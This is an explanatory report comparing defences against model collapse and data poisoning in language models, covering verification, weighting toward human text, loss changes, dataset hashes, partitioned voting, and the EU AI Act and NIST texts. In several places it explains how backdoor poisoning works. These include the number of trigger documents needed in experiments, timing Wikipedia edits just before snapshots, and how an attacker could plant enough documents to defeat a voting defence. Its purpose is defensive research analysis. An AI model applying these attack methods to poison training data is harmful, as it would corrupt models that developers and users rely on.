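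### Checking generated data before reuse

A developer who wants to use generated data can check it first and keep only the good examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that this is promising because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the correct ones 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which candidate to keep, because the one with the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

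Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a verifier has to be in a simple case, where every example has one of two labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After checking, correct examples outnumber wrong ones as long as (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ. This is true when p is below the breakdown point,

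p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

For example, a verifier that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.75, so it works on data with up to three quarters of the labels wrong. Without a verifier, the breakdown point is 0.5. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels is below the breakdown point, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. Real models don't switch so abruptly, but the formula can be used to compare verifiers before training.

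In the eigenvalue task, a new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. With an imperfect verifier, the new model beat the original once the verifier's breakdown point reached about 0.65. A verifier that kept every correct answer could reach this level while letting through about 54% of the wrong ones.

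Choosing a verifier is harder when answers are not simply right or wrong. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large collection of news articles and summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. When they trained a new model on the eighth of these summaries closest to the human-written ones, it performed better than a model trained on the full set of human summaries. This shows that the generated data contained useful examples, but a developer who already had a human summary of every article would have less need for generated ones.

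Of the more realistic verifiers, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the fine-tuned Llama 2, but the summaries it found most predictable were no more useful for training than a random selection. Llama 2's own choices worked better. Feng and colleagues explain that a verifier's usefulness depends on how its judgements relate to the generator's errors, as well as on its own ability. They also suggest that Llama 2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. This helped over one round. Repeatedly choosing the most predictable text could plausibly remove rare material, but the experiment did not test this.

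### Favouring human text

Drayson and colleagues tested a protection for developers who don't know which of their documents are generated. They trained a detector on labelled examples and had it estimate the probability, q, that each document came from a model. They then drew a new training set at random, giving document i the weight

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)^b / Σ(1 − qⱼ)^b,

where b adjusts for the detector's tendency to label too much text as generated. A document that looks human is therefore more likely to enter the training set, and may enter it several times. Because even suspicious documents keep some weight, a mistake by the detector doesn't necessarily exclude a human text.

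Drayson and colleagues tested this weighting over nine generations with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, using mixtures of Wikipedia articles and generated continuations. Perplexity on real text ended lower with the weighting in all 12 comparisons, by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 of them and by 26% in the other. When the pool contained equal amounts of human and generated text, the weighted method did better than training on the human text alone. They take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. However, they drew 50% more examples than the pool contained, so repeated training on the best documents may explain some of the gain.

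The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the experiments involved fine-tuning, not pretraining from scratch. The weighting also made some measures of quality worse. With SmolLM2 at a slightly reduced sampling temperature, it made the output 10% to 13% less similar to human text in two of the three mixtures.

### Changing what the model learns from

Another approach changes the training loss, the penalty that a model is trained to reduce. Language models usually assign high probabilities to the tokens in their own output. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore leave out of the loss any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. The loss for every other token is the usual −log p. This shifts training away from familiar patterns and towards tokens that are harder for the model to predict.

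They explain the idea with a Gaussian that loses variance each round. Removing the values closest to the centre before fitting the next curve makes that curve wider. If the curve would otherwise lose 10% of its variance each round, removing roughly the middle 10% of values would offset the loss. Removing too many each round would make the variance grow without limit, so the share removed has to match the size of the loss.

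Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Gemma models with about one billion parameters. In each round, they regenerated all the earlier training text and added a new batch of human text. To measure forgetting, they asked the models to choose between true and false continuations of passages from the training data. They counted a model as failed when its accuracy on the oldest batch fell below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The Llama model failed between the first and second rounds with the usual loss, and after three rounds with the new one. They report this as a 2.3-fold improvement in the results section, but only as "over 1.7×" in the conclusion.

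The wider benchmark results are less convincing. For Llama trained on Wikipedia articles, the new loss raised the average score by 1.7 percentage points after five rounds of regeneration, but it had raised the score by 1.9 points before any generated text entered the data. The method may simply be a better way to train on this material, with or without generated text.

The effect of a loss that concentrates on surprising tokens may also depend on how the generated text was sampled. When Drayson and colleagues sampled directly from GPT-2's probabilities, without giving likely tokens extra weight, later generations of the model wrote increasingly improbable and incoherent text. Such a loss could make that kind of collapse worse.

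### Controlling sources and copies

A developer can make poisoning harder by choosing where the data comes from and limiting how much any one source contributes. Limiting the amount of text from each site would be more useful than limiting only the number of pages because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer. An attacker could still respond to a limit on text by using more sites.

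Attackers can also exploit the timing of data collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined the Wikipedia snapshots that many developers train on. Editors usually remove vandalism, but an attacker who can predict when a snapshot will copy an article can change it just beforehand. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from public records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming no obstacles such as limits on the rate of edits. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

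"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed two defences for Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order over 24 hours. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles would be protected from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Based on past edits, this would raise the share of vandalism removed in time from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop a false statement that editors failed to recognise.

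Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let users reject changed files, for datasets that consist of web addresses. Several large image datasets adopted hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. The check reliably detects changes, but it also rejects files that have changed harmlessly, such as pictures that a website has resized. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A looser fingerprint that tolerated small changes would keep more images, but attackers could design poisoned pictures to match it.

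Hashes are less useful for a general web crawl, because nobody has a trusted original copy of every page and honest publishers change their pages all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. They leave the details to future work.

### Voting among separately trained models

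Some defences can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a dataset into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one example doesn't move the others. One poisoned example can therefore affect only one classifier and change at most one vote.

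Suppose a developer trains 100 classifiers to choose the dose of a drug. For one patient, 70 choose 5 mg, 20 choose 50 mg and 10 choose other doses. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches a vote from 5 mg to 50 mg and narrows the lead by two. The number of added examples that the result can withstand is half the lead, rounded down:

(70 − 20)/2 = 25.

After 25 such examples, both doses would have 45 votes, and 5 mg would still win if the tie-breaking rule favoured it. If the rule favoured 50 mg, the guarantee would cover only 24 examples. An altered example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The guarantee holds however clever the attack is, but it only means that the answer stays the same, even if most of the classifiers had chosen the wrong dose to begin with.

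The guarantees vary between tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the right answer for at least half the test images even with more than 500 training images added or removed. The number was 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, raised the share of images with a guarantee by up to 4.77 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the approach applies to backdoors as well as to attacks without a trigger, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool an unpoisoned model.

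Having separately trained models vote on each answer would be an expensive defence for a large language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the vote would need a lead of about 500 for the correct answer, and so at least 500 models. Each model would learn from only a small part of the data. Free text is also harder to vote on than a short list of doses.

A weaker version without a formal guarantee might still help. If a developer split the data among ten models, each would receive about 25 of 250 scattered poisoned documents. In the Souly experiments, even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. The attacker would need about 2,500 documents for all ten models to receive 250 each, or 1,500 for a majority to do so if the attacker could choose where the documents went. This is an inference from experiments on single models, and the attacker could plant more documents.

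### Retraining on clean data

A model trained from scratch on data with all the poison removed cannot learn the backdoor from that data. However, retraining is expensive, and the developer must either find the poison or start from a collection known to be clean. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is cheaper but less reliable. Souly and colleagues weakened some backdoors this way, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training.

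Retraining is a more dependable remedy for collapse than for poisoning if the real data still exists. The developer only has to restore enough of the original material, rather than find a few harmful documents. In Drayson and colleagues' experiments, every generation started from the same pretrained model, so the damage could pass between generations only through the training text. Replacing that text with the original articles would remove the cause. But if nobody had kept the documents about a rare antidote, retraining could not recover them.

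### Testing each protection against the other problem

Few researchers have tested one defence against both collapse and poisoning. Many entries in the table are therefore inferences from how the defences work and from experiments on each problem separately.

| Protection | Effect on collapse | Effect on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| More real data | Slows or prevents it | Doesn't dilute a fixed number of backdoor examples in the experiments so far |
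| Verifying generated data | Helps if the verifier is good enough | Removes only falsehoods that the verifier can recognise |
| Favouring human text | Raises the share of real data | Gives more weight to poison written by people |
| Ignoring confident predictions | Helps to preserve rare material | Leaves surprising poison at full weight |
| Hashes of original files | Preserve a collection of real data | Block later changes, but not poison already present |
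| Voting among models | May lose rare facts | Limits the effect of each poisoned example |
| An archive from before generative models | Excludes generated text | Keeps any old poison |
| Trimming outliers | Speeds it up | Removes crude poison |
| Regenerating the data | Adds another round to the loop | May remove some poison |

Collecting more real data can make poisoning easier. If one web document in ten million contained the same backdoor, a collection of a billion documents would include about 100 poisoned ones. A collection of 2.5 billion would include about 250, which was enough for the attack in the Souly experiments. More data might help against a false fact without a trigger, but only if it included accurate pages on the same subject.

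Favouring human text could also increase exposure to poison. Suppose half of a pool is human writing, and a perfect detector gives all the weight to that half. If the developer draws 50% more examples than the pool contains, as Drayson and colleagues did, each human document appears about three times. One hundred documents containing a trigger and planted response typed by a person would supply about 300 training examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated copies are as effective as separate documents. If an attacker had used a chatbot to write the poison, the same weighting would help to exclude it.

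Verification has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues' breakdown point concerns the overall share of wrong examples, but an attacker may need to corrupt only one subject. If every example about a rare drug gives the wrong dose, the overall error rate hardly changes, and the verifier may approve the data unless it can check the dose.

The *FORTIFAI* loss is also poorly suited to stopping an attacker, although the paper uses "poisoning" to describe recursive training on synthetic data. The loss excludes tokens that the model predicts confidently, which removes many tokens from clean documents but not the random text that follows a trigger. The poison may therefore have a larger share of the influence on training.

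An archive collected before about 2022 would contain very little chatbot text, so it would be valuable for preventing collapse. But it could still contain poisoned data, because attackers, vandals and spammers were already active by then. The edits that Carlini and colleagues studied came from January 2021 to June 2022. The archive also has to contain the original files, not just web addresses whose content may have changed since. Even a perfect archive would contain no information about medicines approved after it was collected.

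The clearest conflict concerns unusual examples. Trimming outliers would easily remove a point at 50 from data that otherwise lies close to 0, but rare and accurate data also lies in the tails. Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian to a very large sample, removes the top 1% and bottom 1% of values and fits the next Gaussian to what remains. The cut-offs are 2.326 standard deviations from the mean, and the trimming multiplies the variance by

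1 − 2(2.326)(0.0267)/0.98 ≈ 0.873,

where 0.0267 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. After ten rounds, the variance is 0.873^10, or about 26% of its original value. By comparison, sampling error alone would typically leave about 90% after ten rounds with only 100 samples each. A filter that removes the least predictable 2% of documents might similarly discard gibberish poison along with unusual human writing, although text isn't distributed like a Gaussian.

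A vote can also suppress rare information. If only 20 documents mention an antidote and the developer divides the data among 100 models, at most 20 models will learn about it from those documents. The rest could outvote them with a more common but wrong treatment. If the developer then trained the next model on the winning answers, its training data might not mention the antidote at all.

Regenerating a dataset to remove poison may eliminate gibberish and many backdoors, but it can keep false claims and lose other rare material. The process also contributes to model collapse.

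Provenance records can help with both problems, but developers need different information for each. To prevent collapse, they need to know whether a model produced a document and, if so, what data that model learned from. To prevent poisoning, they need to know who could have altered the document and whether those people are trustworthy. A record showing that a pharmacist wrote a page in 2019 makes it safe to count the page as human writing, but someone may have changed a dose listed on it since. A page that a reliable company generated with a chatbot and labelled honestly is unlikely to be poisoned, but it could still contribute to collapse.

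### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Ordinary generated text doesn't change in response to a developer's defences. If a filter removes 90% of the generated text in a representative sample, it should remove about the same share of similar text collected later. It may do worse when new models appear or when people disguise chatbot writing to avoid detection, but these people are usually trying to fool readers or search engines, not to damage the next model.

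A poisoner can choose an attack that the defence misses. Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks in a test. An attacker who knows the filter will use the remaining attack, and the filter will stop none of that attacker's documents. For poisoning, the worst result is therefore more informative than the average, and a defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

Ramirez and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model, its training data and the defence. In a grey-box test, the attacker may know the model and the data but not the defence. They say that researchers usually use the grey-box setting to evaluate defences against adversarial attacks. Such a test shows how well a defence works while it remains secret, which may not be long if many developers use the same published filter. Levine and Feizi's voting method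 doesn't depend on secrecy because its guarantee covers every attack up to a certain size, although a larger attack may still succeed.

Anthropic nevertheless describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". Its team argues that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. For instance, a developer could use a detection method invented after the attacker published the pages. The effect also has to survive later training. The team used this argument to explain why publishing its results would help defenders more than attackers.

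The argument is reasonable for a single training run, but the defender has the advantage only if inspecting the data can reveal the poison. Even a careful inspection may miss a hidden trigger. An attacker can also study a released model, learn which poison worked and publish better poison before the next crawl. Over several versions of a model, the two sides take turns, so it is less clear who has the advantage.

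A defence applied after the attacker has acted can also conflict with protection against collapse. A developer could discard a random two thirds of the collected data, which would leave about 83 of 250 poisoned documents, probably too few for the backdoor in the Souly experiments. But if only three documents described an antidote, the chance of discarding all three would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. The attacker could compensate by planting three times as many documents, but the people who wrote about the antidote would have no reason to write more.

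### How official texts divide the two

The European Union's AI Act deals with feedback loops and data poisoning in separate paragraphs of Article 15, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that keep learning after they are on the market to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Paragraph 5, on security, calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data.

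The paragraph on feedback loops covers only part of what researchers call model collapse, because it mentions biased outputs but not the loss of rare information. It also might not apply to a developer who trains each new model separately on a web crawl, since none of those models keeps learning after its release. The paragraph on poisoning isn't limited to models that keep learning.

These requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

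The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks, so it includes data poisoning but not accidental model collapse. Its categories could apply if someone deliberately used a feedback loop to damage a model.

*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, groups the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Model collapse is not one of them. The closest is data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data, but this can happen without any generated text because the world changes. The guidance recommends tracking provenance and verifying that files have not changed. Provenance records could also help a developer limit generated text, but an integrity check would not identify it, because the check only shows whether a file has changed.
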